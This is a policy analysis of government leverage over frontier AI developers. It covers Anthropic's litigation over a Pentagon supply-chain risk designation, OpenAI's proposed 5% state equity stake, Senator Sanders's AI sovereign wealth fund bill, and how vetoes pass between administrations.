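On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also challenges the findings on notice, due process and retaliation. Frazier (2026) supports the first argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

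Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief for Anthropic a week later. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth had reached his conclusion before looking for reasons. He announced the designation four days before he signed it, which supports their argument. The officials also warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

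In November, a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief against Anthropic, citing the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI. On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the definition can cover any supplier whose software declines a task.

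The full court had announced no decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. Until the court acts, the second designation stays in force. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use it.

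### Who should decide on lawful military use

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon before the D.C. Circuit panel. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

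Thayer objects to a supplier that stays in the military's systems while reserving control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. If an officer had to call a company for permission during an operation, an unelected executive would take part in a military decision. Anthropic describes its limits as fixed contract terms, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. But even a fixed term can leave a commander unsure whether a planned use is allowed.

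Hegseth was wrong, though, to describe Anthropic's refusal as a veto. A supplier that refuses to sell for a particular purpose leaves the customer free to go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. But a refusal comes closer to a veto if there is only one adequate supplier. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael later admitted the Pentagon had been wrong to rely solely on one model.

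The Pentagon has a good case for refusing to buy a model with limits it dislikes, and for keeping that model out of weapons its contractors build. These steps reduce the danger it cites, that Claude will refuse a task during an operation. Hegseth's original ban would also have stopped a boot supplier from using Claude for its accounting. That restriction does nothing to reduce the danger, and it is hard to explain except as punishment.

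### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The government contracts Anthropic lost were small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate it reported on 12 February. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Harris and Cho found only one contract with the company in the public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960.

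The effect on private customers was potentially much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. In a lawsuit, where it had good reason to choose a high figure, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

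Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May, more than three times the February figure. The government cited this growth as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this evidence little weight because she had suspended most of the measures in March. Rapid growth also doesn't rule out a large loss, since Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

Consumers rewarded Anthropic, at least briefly. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Some people reportedly deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. Such support helps a developer with millions of private users, but it would do little for one that sells mainly to governments.

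### The suppliers that accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It claimed to have secured safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. By 1 May the Pentagon had arranged to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic. That included Maven, Palantir's military data system, which now uses models from OpenAI and xAI.

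The change was slow and incomplete. An order of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. For months, therefore, the military kept using a model that it officially considered an unacceptable risk. Michael says users of Maven like the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the government platform, so the remark is weak evidence of which model is best.

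Competition makes a single refusal a weak check on the state. If each of *n* adequate suppliers refuses with probability *r*, and each decides independently:

> Chance that the government finds no supplier = *r*ⁿ

If each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing, a government with one supplier fails to get what it wants 80% of the time, while a government with eight fails about 17% of the time. Competition lets customers leave a company with a bad chief executive, but it also lets a government turn to another supplier when a chief executive refuses on principle.

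Suppliers do not really decide independently of one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and objections from staff at several companies at once could make a joint refusal more likely. But the designation discourages refusal, because all suppliers can see what may happen to them if they refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

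Anthropic's refusal still delayed full use of frontier AI on the military's own terms, and it made the public aware of two uses that the parties had been discussing in private. But it could not prevent either use, because only a law that binds the government, whichever model it buys, could do that.

### If the government had also held a veto

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it would have found it harder to do without outside capital, because it has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity. On 1 June, three months after the designation, it filed for a stock-market listing. If its charter had required the government's consent to issue new shares, officials could have refused or delayed that consent.

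The earlier bargaining rule, under which a firm concedes if conceding costs less than the expected loss from refusing, illustrates the difference. Suppose dropping the two limits would have cost Anthropic $3 billion, mainly in lost staff and customers. The chance in each row is the chance that the government withholds the item and the courts allow it. All the figures here are invented.

| What the government can withhold | Value to the company | Chance of losing it | Expected cost of refusing | Result |
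|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | $0.2 billion | 100% | $0.2 billion | The company refuses |
| All defence-related business | $4 billion | 50% | $2 billion | The company refuses |
| Consent to raise new capital | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion | The company concedes |

The threat to a company's financing works even though officials are less likely to carry it out. A company that cared enough about its limits might still refuse, but it could run short of money to train its next model. If it did, its limits would apply only to a product that fewer and fewer people wanted.

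A veto over appointments would work more slowly, because it would not have let Hegseth dismiss Amodei. But if directors needed the government's consent to serve another term, officials could reject those who supported the limits until the board changed its position. A right to remove the chief executive would be far more dangerous, because the government could replace him with someone willing to sign.

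A veto over new shares would also have been harder for Anthropic to challenge in court. Anthropic won in California largely because Trump and Hegseth announced their punishment on social media and explained why. An official with a veto could leave a request unanswered and give no reason. Lin was able to suspend the government's orders within 27 days, but forcing an official to consent is harder than suspending an order. The government might also argue that it was acting as a shareholder and deserved the greater freedom that courts allow it as an employer or a customer. Lin refused to apply that looser test, partly because the ban on private business went far beyond the government's own contracts. A refusal under a charter that Anthropic had accepted would look much less exceptional.

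## Capture: when incumbents want the state as an owner

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what officials can do to a developer they dislike. A veto can also fail because officials are too close to a developer and use their power to protect it, and some companies may want that closeness. In mid-2026, OpenAI suggested giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $43 billion, while officials were still deciding when it could release its newest models widely.

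### How a veto comes to serve the firm

A state that owns part of a developer loses money when it holds the developer back. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest in decisions about limiting the company's releases. This conflict arises when the government has both a financial stake in a company and the power to restrain it, so a golden share with no economic value, like the one in US Steel, does not create it.

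A government can also come to depend on a developer. If an army runs on one company's models, and the people who best understand the models' dangers work for that company, officials will hesitate to use a veto that might weaken it. The Pentagon took months to replace Claude even after declaring Anthropic a security risk. Officials' own expertise can be fragile too. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that after Trump's June order on voluntary reviews, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop similar work while they implemented the order.

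Finally, a government can use its power of approval against a favoured firm's rivals. A developer gains if officials approve its models faster than a competitor's. American Action Forum warns that a company could also use the government's seat on its board to press for rules that keep newcomers out. The export controls of June 2026 gave OpenAI that kind of advantage over Anthropic for 18 days, although the government owned no shares in either company.

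### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% offer

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, Sam Altman later suggested to officials that OpenAI and other leading American developers, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, each hand over 5% of their equity. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents.

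The administration had not settled who would hold the shares. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Press reports on the offer do not say who would vote the shares. Spreading them across millions of children's accounts might give officials little influence, whereas a fund under the Commerce Department could give its secretary the influence of a large shareholder.

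Altman made the offer while trying to limit the government's other powers over his company. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* notes that he had spent weeks urging Congress to fund AI testing rather than require official approval for models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. But Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the release delays, so the delays cannot have been his original motive.

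### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June 2026. His bill, S. 4825, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the equity of large AI companies, payable in shares. According to his office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that passed the threshold later would pay within 90 days. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

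A trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage it. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could come from one party, and one seat would go to an AI safety expert and another to a labour representative. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, says the commission would also name representatives to each company's board.

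| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 5% | 50% |
| Who would hold the shares | Undecided: a wealth fund or Trump Accounts | A Treasury trust fund |
| Who would vote them | Not specified | Seven commissioners |
| Whether rivals are covered | Only if they agree, or Congress compels them | Yes, above $200 million in annual AI receipts |

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. The bill would create an ownership veto over every question that goes to shareholders, far broader than US Steel's list. It is less clear how this would work at Anthropic, where the founders' Class F share already carries a majority on most questions. Like other ownership vetoes, this one would not cover most training and internal use, although the commission's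 board representatives could ask about them.

### Income and oversight

Wu asks which forms of state ownership spread AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The 5% offer would mostly provide income, since the holders of the other 95% could outvote the government. Sanders wants to spread the gains and strengthen oversight, but these aims conflict.

The fund would have to pay out 5% of its market value every year. Sanders values it at $7 trillion, so the first payment would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But developers tend to spend their profits instead of distributing them, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund would then probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding each year:

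> Stake after one year = 50% × 0.95 = 47.5%
> Stake after ten years = 50% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%

The commission would lose its guaranteed power to block after the first sale of shares. To keep that power, it could press companies to pay large dividends, but this would require them to make profits. The same commissioners must promote both public safety and "financial solvency", and these duties could conflict when a safety measure is costly.

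### What each side stands to gain

To calculate a stake's effect on the state's finances, let *s* be the state's share of a company, *V* the company's value, and *d* the fraction of that value that a new safety rule would destroy.

> Loss to the state = *s* × *d* × *V*

At the $852 billion valuation in the Financial Times report, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, so a rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost a state holding that stake about $4.3 billion. At November's valuation of about $1.25 trillion, the loss would be about $6.3 billion.

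The other shareholders give up a fraction *s* of the company, so they gain only if the state's goodwill raises the company's value by more than *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Stake | Value at $852 billion | State's loss if a rule cuts the value by a tenth | Rise in value the other owners need to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion | 5.3% |
| 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | 100% |

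OpenAI's owners would recover the cost of giving the state a 5% stake if doing so raised the company's value by about $45 billion. Faster approvals, government contracts or cheaper borrowing could plausibly add that much. To recover the cost of giving away 50%, they would need the company's value to double, which no favour is likely to achieve. This helps explain why a developer might volunteer 5% but not 50%.

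The state's loss seems less alarming when compared with a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion a year. The government also already benefits when companies succeed, because it taxes their profits at 21%. If a company earns $100 before tax, the government takes $21, and a 5% stake entitles it to about $4 of the remaining $79. The stake therefore raises the government's share of the company's pre-tax profits from 21% to about 25%, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%.

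But OpenAI is not yet profitable. Lichtenberg cites internal documents that project a $14 billion loss for 2026, so tax revenue from its profits may be years away, whereas the value of a stake would appear in the government's portfolio at once. A president can boast about a rising share price, as Trump has done with Intel, and may not want to explain why his regulators made it fall. Taxes also apply to every company, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give the state a reason to prefer OpenAI's success to Anthropic's.

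### Do governments go easier on what they own?

The most relevant evidence comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which compared publicly owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities with privately owned ones that do the same work under the same environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (about 89% public).

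The statistical models adjusted for factors such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years. The measure of leniency covered only facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
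| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently. Only the result for fines is clear evidence of leniency. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result is still meaningful because their data cover almost every utility of that size. The result fairly describes how regulators treated those utilities, but it gives little reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

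There is little other research on the question. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 1999 study by Evan Ringquist and Craig Emmert as evidence that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, however, concluded in 2008 that public and private water systems differed little in compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that those results, read closely, include several differences and broadly agree with their own.

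None of this evidence tests the effect of a 5% government stake in a frontier developer. Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules, so the regulator usually had no financial interest in the facility it regulated. Unlike those facilities, a company that is 5% public still answers mainly to private investors. Governments also did not choose at random which hospitals and utilities to own, so some unmeasured difference between public and private facilities might explain the results.

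Konisky and Teodoro's explanations apply unevenly to AI. One is that fining a public agency punishes the public the regulator serves. This reason would be weak for a developer in which the state held 5%, because private owners would bear 95% of a fine. Another is that regulators depend on the body they regulate, or cannot credibly threaten to close it. Konisky and Teodoro observe that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. A government whose army relied on one developer's models would face the same difficulty even if it owned no shares in that developer.

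Public bodies can also get around regulators by appealing to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of official and court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. Congress might be similarly sympathetic to a developer that shared its profits with every American household.

### The critics' case

R Street argues that the usual checks on political interference stop working when a government is both regulator and shareholder. Its best example of capture is Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake after privatising it in 1996. It says the company used its privileged position to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network, and that German broadband fell behind as a result. Deutsche Telekom is a much closer comparison to a minority stake in a developer than a town's waterworks is. But R Street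 doesn't estimate how much the stake mattered, and former monopolies can lobby hard without a state shareholder.

In R Street's other examples, the state interferes with a company rather than favouring it. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, so it could block a board-backed resolution on voting rights. At Airbus, France and Germany fought over which country's workers would lose their jobs. These cases show that a minority shareholder with political power can get much more than its votes would suggest, which counts against any claim that a 5% stake would be passive.

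The Wall Street Journal's editorial board made the capture argument more directly in *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, published in Hindustan Times. It noted that OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030 while taking in about $2 billion a month. A state that owned shares would not want to lose money on them, so lenders might expect a rescue and charge OpenAI less interest. The stake might also bring federal contracts and faster approval of models and data centre permits. These are predictions, but they explain why a company short of cash might want the state as an owner. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one with other money.

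David Sacks fears the state more than the company, warning that a government with direct control of AI could "rewrite history" and enforce ideological conformity (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His objection applies to the 50% plan much more than to a small stake. Adam Thierer's concern that a state will protect the firms it has chosen to back applies to both.

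### Three proposed safeguards

Supporters of public ownership answer many of these objections. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook its civic benefits. Kalash proposes that the state take warrants or small non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy. The returns would go into a separate fund with strong barriers between its managers and regulators. He also insists that a stake must not protect a company from competition law, liability, safety rules or competition for government contracts.

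Shares without votes would stop officials from using shareholder meetings to direct a developer, but the state would still have a financial interest, because a safety rule lowers the value of voting and non-voting shares alike. Warrants can make that interest stronger. Suppose a warrant lets the state buy shares at $20 when the market price is $25, a gain of $5 per share. If a new rule cuts the price by a tenth, to $22.50, the gain halves.

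Equal stakes across the industry would remove the state's financial reason to favour one company. If a slow approval moved $1 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, a state with 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $50 million, while a state with 5% of both would gain nothing. But equal stakes would make a rule that applies to every company more costly to the state. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies his bill covers are worth about $14 trillion. If the state held 5% of all of them, a rule that cut their value by a tenth would cost it $70 billion, compared with $4.3 billion if it held 5% of OpenAI alone.

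OpenAI's version also depends on rivals agreeing to join. Semafor reported in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to government stakes. If only some developers gave the state shares, it would own part of those firms while regulating all of them, which is close to the arrangement critics fear most. Sanders's compulsory tax handles this better because the state would also own half of any newcomer that grew large enough, so it would have little financial reason to protect established firms from newcomers.

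An independent fund would help most if the agency that approves models had no part in running it. Officials could then refuse a release without answering for the fund's losses. The commission in Sanders's bill meets much of this standard on paper, with its limit on party membership and strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the published summary includes no limit on a president's power to dismiss commissioners. A president free to replace them at will could direct half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

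None of these safeguards reduces the state's dependence on the developer. A government that relies on one company to supply its army and give it technical advice will find it hard to refuse that company anything, whoever owns the shares. The more direct remedies are a second supplier and evaluators whose salaries and access do not depend on the company. Legislators could also give the state a veto without a claim on profits, and collect the public's share of AI's gains through taxes on every company.

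### The stakes Washington already holds

The American government has bought into companies so quickly that published totals soon go out of date. The Cato Institute counted roughly 20 companies in early June 2026, according to Lichtenberg. By July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* had recorded 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, 17 of them by the Commerce Department. In August, the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* counted 31 equity deals. The latest figure is 40 companies, from Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (19 November 2026). The Wall Street Journal's October tally of 43 is higher because it counts deals rather than companies, and definitions of a stake also vary.

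Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such stakes had led to favours. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) points out that unlisted companies, such as the chip-technology firm xLight, file nothing with the stock-market regulator about the government's holding. It also reports that when the government took its shares in Intel, it gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits. This was part of a bargain rather than leniency by a regulator, but it left Intel with fewer public obligations once the state became an owner.

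A president may also have his own money at stake. According to Fortune, accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Even so, a president who owned shares in a developer could profit from approving its models.

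### Where the proposals stand

Trump seemed to welcome the idea of AI stakes on 5 June, when he told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies". No agreement had followed by early December. The talks with OpenAI were still "conceptual" when the Financial Times reported them. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which the government used for its Intel stake, does not cover AI developers. Lutnick's preferred vehicle, a sovereign wealth fund, does not exist because the administration dropped an earlier plan for one in 2025 over concerns about the national debt.

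Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted when he published the text. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

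OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing, which could take place in 2027 and may make its offer harder to carry out. Before the listing, a fairly small group of investors could agree to give up 5%. Afterward, the directors would have to justify the gift to public shareholders, who could sue.

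## What changes when another party inherits the veto

The next administration will inherit the shares the federal government has bought since 2025, as it would any veto over an AI developer. The government's right to block plant closures at US Steel lasts until June 2035, past two presidential elections, although Trump's personal role ends when he leaves office. Someone who supports a veto because they trust its current holder also has to consider later holders.

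If two successive holders of a veto each have a 2% chance of abusing it and a third has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one abuses it is about 23%. Most of that risk comes from the least trustworthy holder.

### Limits or last-minute use

One theory predicts that a party expecting to lose office will limit the powers it leaves behind. The political scientist Terry Moe applied this idea to government agencies in 1990. He argued that politicians design agencies to protect their own policies from later governments, because they know their opponents will eventually control those agencies.

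Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, makes a similar argument about judges. A strong court restrains whoever governs, which makes it a kind of insurance for politicians who may soon be in opposition. In his model, they accept such a court if:

> Chance of losing office × expected cost of losing > cost of being restrained by the court

Ginsburg used data from Eastern Europe covering 18 countries and found that courts were stronger and more independent where the largest party was weaker. This counts against the theory that a dominant party accepts a strong court to reassure smaller parties. But 18 countries is a small sample, and the result concerns new constitutions, whose drafters did not yet know who would win. In Italy, the Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while the constitution was being written, then delayed setting it up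 once in government. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court but championed it in opposition.

The opposite prediction is that a party in danger of losing will use its powers while it can. In *Judges and Politicians*, Maria Popova argues that political competition makes courts less independent in countries that are neither secure democracies nor secure autocracies, because weak governments need obedient judges more than strong governments do. A president facing defeat might likewise press a developer for favours before the election.

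A departing government could also protect its influence without weakening the veto. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou find that American political appointees are more willing to delegate authority to civil servants who share their views, especially in the last months before another party takes over. If appointees delegated a veto this way, the new president would have less control over it, but a developer would face the same power, held by people the outgoing party chose. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe argues more generally that political institutions do not always benefit everyone, because a side with enough power can force an arrangement on people it harms.

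### When a government would limit its own veto

Suppose a government can either leave its veto unlimited or pass a law that confines every holder to published safety grounds. Unlimited use would be worth 10 points to the government before the next election. If its opponent won and held the same unlimited veto, the government's party would lose 20 points. Leaving aside anything it would gain after winning:

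> The government limits the veto if its chance of defeat × 20 is greater than 10

At a 30% chance of defeat, the expected loss is 6 points and the government leaves the veto unlimited. At 60%, the expected loss is 12 points and it accepts limits. The break-even point is 50%.

This assumes that a new government can undo what the old one did. But some uses of a veto are permanent, or nearly so. For example, a government might let two developers merge in return for a favour. Their staff and computing systems would be very hard to separate later. If the benefit continued after the government lost office, its gain might rise from 10 points to 15. If the opponent could also do something permanent, the loss might rise from 20 to 40.

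| Whose use is permanent? | Gain from an unlimited veto | Loss if the opponent holds it | At a 30% chance of defeat | At a 60% chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 10 | 20 | Expected loss 6: no limits | Expected loss 12: limits |
| Only the government's | 15 | 20 | Expected loss 6: no limits | Expected loss 12: no limits |
| Both sides' | 15 | 40 | Expected loss 12: no limits | Expected loss 24: limits |

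If a government can use the veto to permanent effect, it has less reason to accept limits on it when acting first would leave its opponent little to do, but more reason when the opponent could do lasting damage of its own.

The government might also use the veto to improve its chance of winning re-election. In the bottom row, if favours from a developer cut the chance of defeat from 60% to 30%, the expected loss falls from 24 points to 12 and the government no longer wants limits. The insurance theory therefore works best where the government cannot use the veto to influence elections.

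A government could also use the veto freely and give it up only after losing an election. An American president who loses in November 2028 will have 74 days before his successor takes office. He would need Congress to remove a veto set by statute, but he could probably surrender one held through a golden share if the company agreed. The next president would then have to bargain to get it back.

### How Polish governments treat the companies they inherit

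Poland has unusually good data on how elections affect state-controlled companies. *How Do Politicians Capture a State?* (Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek, 2022) covers about 12,000 Polish joint-stock companies from 2001 to 2017. Managers and supervisory board members changed more often in state-owned companies than in private ones. These changes peaked on average three months after a new government took office, and somewhat earlier on supervisory boards.

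*Rent-seeking by politicians in state-owned enterprises* (Totleben, Szarzec and Kardziejonek, 2019) gives detailed rates for a smaller sample over the same years. They counted a company as state-owned if the state held more than 25% of it. They also counted each appointment and each dismissal as a separate change, so replacing one person counts twice.

| | State-owned companies | Private companies |
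|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 369 | 3,156 |
| Changes on both kinds of board | 24,493 | 87,845 |
| Average changes per company per month | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Lowest and highest monthly average | 0.10 to 1.11 | 0.07 to 0.38 |

After elections, state-owned companies averaged more than 0.6 changes a month, whichever party won. At that rate, a company would replace three or four people a year. These are simple averages, so differences in industry or board size may explain part of the overall gap between state-owned and private companies. Those differences would not explain why changes in state-owned companies rise after elections.

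Changes also rose before most elections, which fits the prediction that parties use their power while they can. Totleben and colleagues suggest that governments dismissed their own people to give them severance pay, then appointed others who would receive it when the next government dismissed them. There was no such rise before the 2011 election, which the ruling party, Civic Platform, probably expected to win and did. This is suggestive, but one election is weak evidence, and the paper does not trace the severance payments.

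The pattern continued in a milder form after the 2023 election. Civic Coalition, led by Civic Platform, had promised to dismiss every board member at state-controlled companies and recruit replacements on merit. XYZ's *State-owned enterprises* reports that by January 2026 almost all the chief executives at nearly 30 leading companies had been replaced, and that another 12 changes had followed, about one every two months. XYZ puts the rate during the first term of the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party, at one every 20 days, though the samples may differ. XYZ also finds that most of the new executives were experienced managers.

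Civic Coalition had attacked political appointments while in opposition, but it was less willing to limit its own power to make them. Poland 2050, a smaller party in the government, proposed keeping people tied to the governing parties off management boards. Its first bill stalled in committee without Civic Coalition's support, and a deputy minister objected that the proposal would strip the government of control over the companies. A revised draft was still pending in January 2026.

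Such turnover isn't inevitable. Zbigniew Jagiełło ran the bank PKO BP from 2009 to 2021 and kept his job when Law and Justice took power in 2015. But a government that chooses a company's managers can influence much else the company does. In Poland, this included a state-controlled oil company's purchase of regional newspapers.

If a golden share carried only a right of refusal, a new government would have less power than this, since it could at most block appointments.

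### The United States after the 2026 elections

The November elections changed control of Congress but not of the presidency. From January, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Trump and his appointees keep the US Steel veto, export controls and the power over foreign takeovers until January 2029.

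To limit those powers, Congress would normally have to pass a law, which Trump could veto. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes his promise to "become Mr. Veto", although he added that he would probably make deals eventually. An override takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and all the Democrats support a bill:

> House: 290 votes needed − 250 Democrats = 40 Republicans
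> Senate: 67 votes needed − 56 Democrats = 11 Republicans

Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which means winning over at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes, but that a strong one would struggle to survive a veto.

Congress cannot give itself a right to cancel presidential decisions by majority vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out such arrangements in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed their resolution and the House failed to override him.

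Powers that expire are much easier to limit, because the president needs Congress to renew them. Democrats can therefore demand conditions for renewing the Defense Production Act, unless the outgoing Congress passes a long extension in December. A long extension would secure these emergency powers for Trump and for his successor, who may be a Democrat.

Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills. For example, it could bar departments from spending money to acquire stakes in AI developers, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block the ban. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to pass such a condition, and a dispute could shut down part of the government.

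Democrats will be able to investigate without Trump's signature or Republican votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will begin in early 2027. Committees could ask for the unpublished US Steel agreement, or for messages between developers and the officials who delayed their models in June. An inquiry cannot reverse a refusal, and the administration may fight a subpoena in court. But officials will find it harder to make private threats if they may have to explain them under oath. The Senate can also reject nominees for important posts, although this does not remove the officials already there.

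New AI laws could, however, add to Trump's power. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. If Democrats gave the institute a veto over releases without strong protection from political interference, Trump's appointees would hold it first, and an unknown successor would inherit it two years later.

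If the insurance theory is right, Congress might win Republican support for limits on the use of state vetoes by delaying them until 20 January 2029. Neither party knows who will be president then, so both would have some reason to want protection. Trump might also sign a law that would not restrain him. But the limits would not apply during the next two years, which Wiblin thinks may be the most important in AI's development.

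Meanwhile, the administration still deals directly with companies. On 3 December it agreed dates with the signatories of the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The monitoring teams and outside auditors are due by 31 December, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January.

Trump has also considered buying into Nvidia. Mint reports that after the elections he said it was "probably not too late" for a government stake. This is poor evidence for the prediction that a weakened party uses its power while it can, because he was already buying stakes when Republicans controlled Congress. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* notes that he also expressed concern about the legal risks of an Nvidia deal. A Democratic president would inherit any stake Trump bought, which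 ought to worry Republicans who expect to lose in 2028.

### Planning for more than one holder

Suppose a developer needs consent to start a data centre in 2028 and again to expand it in 2030. The party that currently holds the veto approves 90% of such requests, but there is a 60% chance that another party will take over between the two requests and approve only half. The developer's chance of getting both consents is about 59%, compared with 81% if the current holder stayed. The developer might therefore build a smaller site, build abroad if its charter allows, or choose projects that need no consent.

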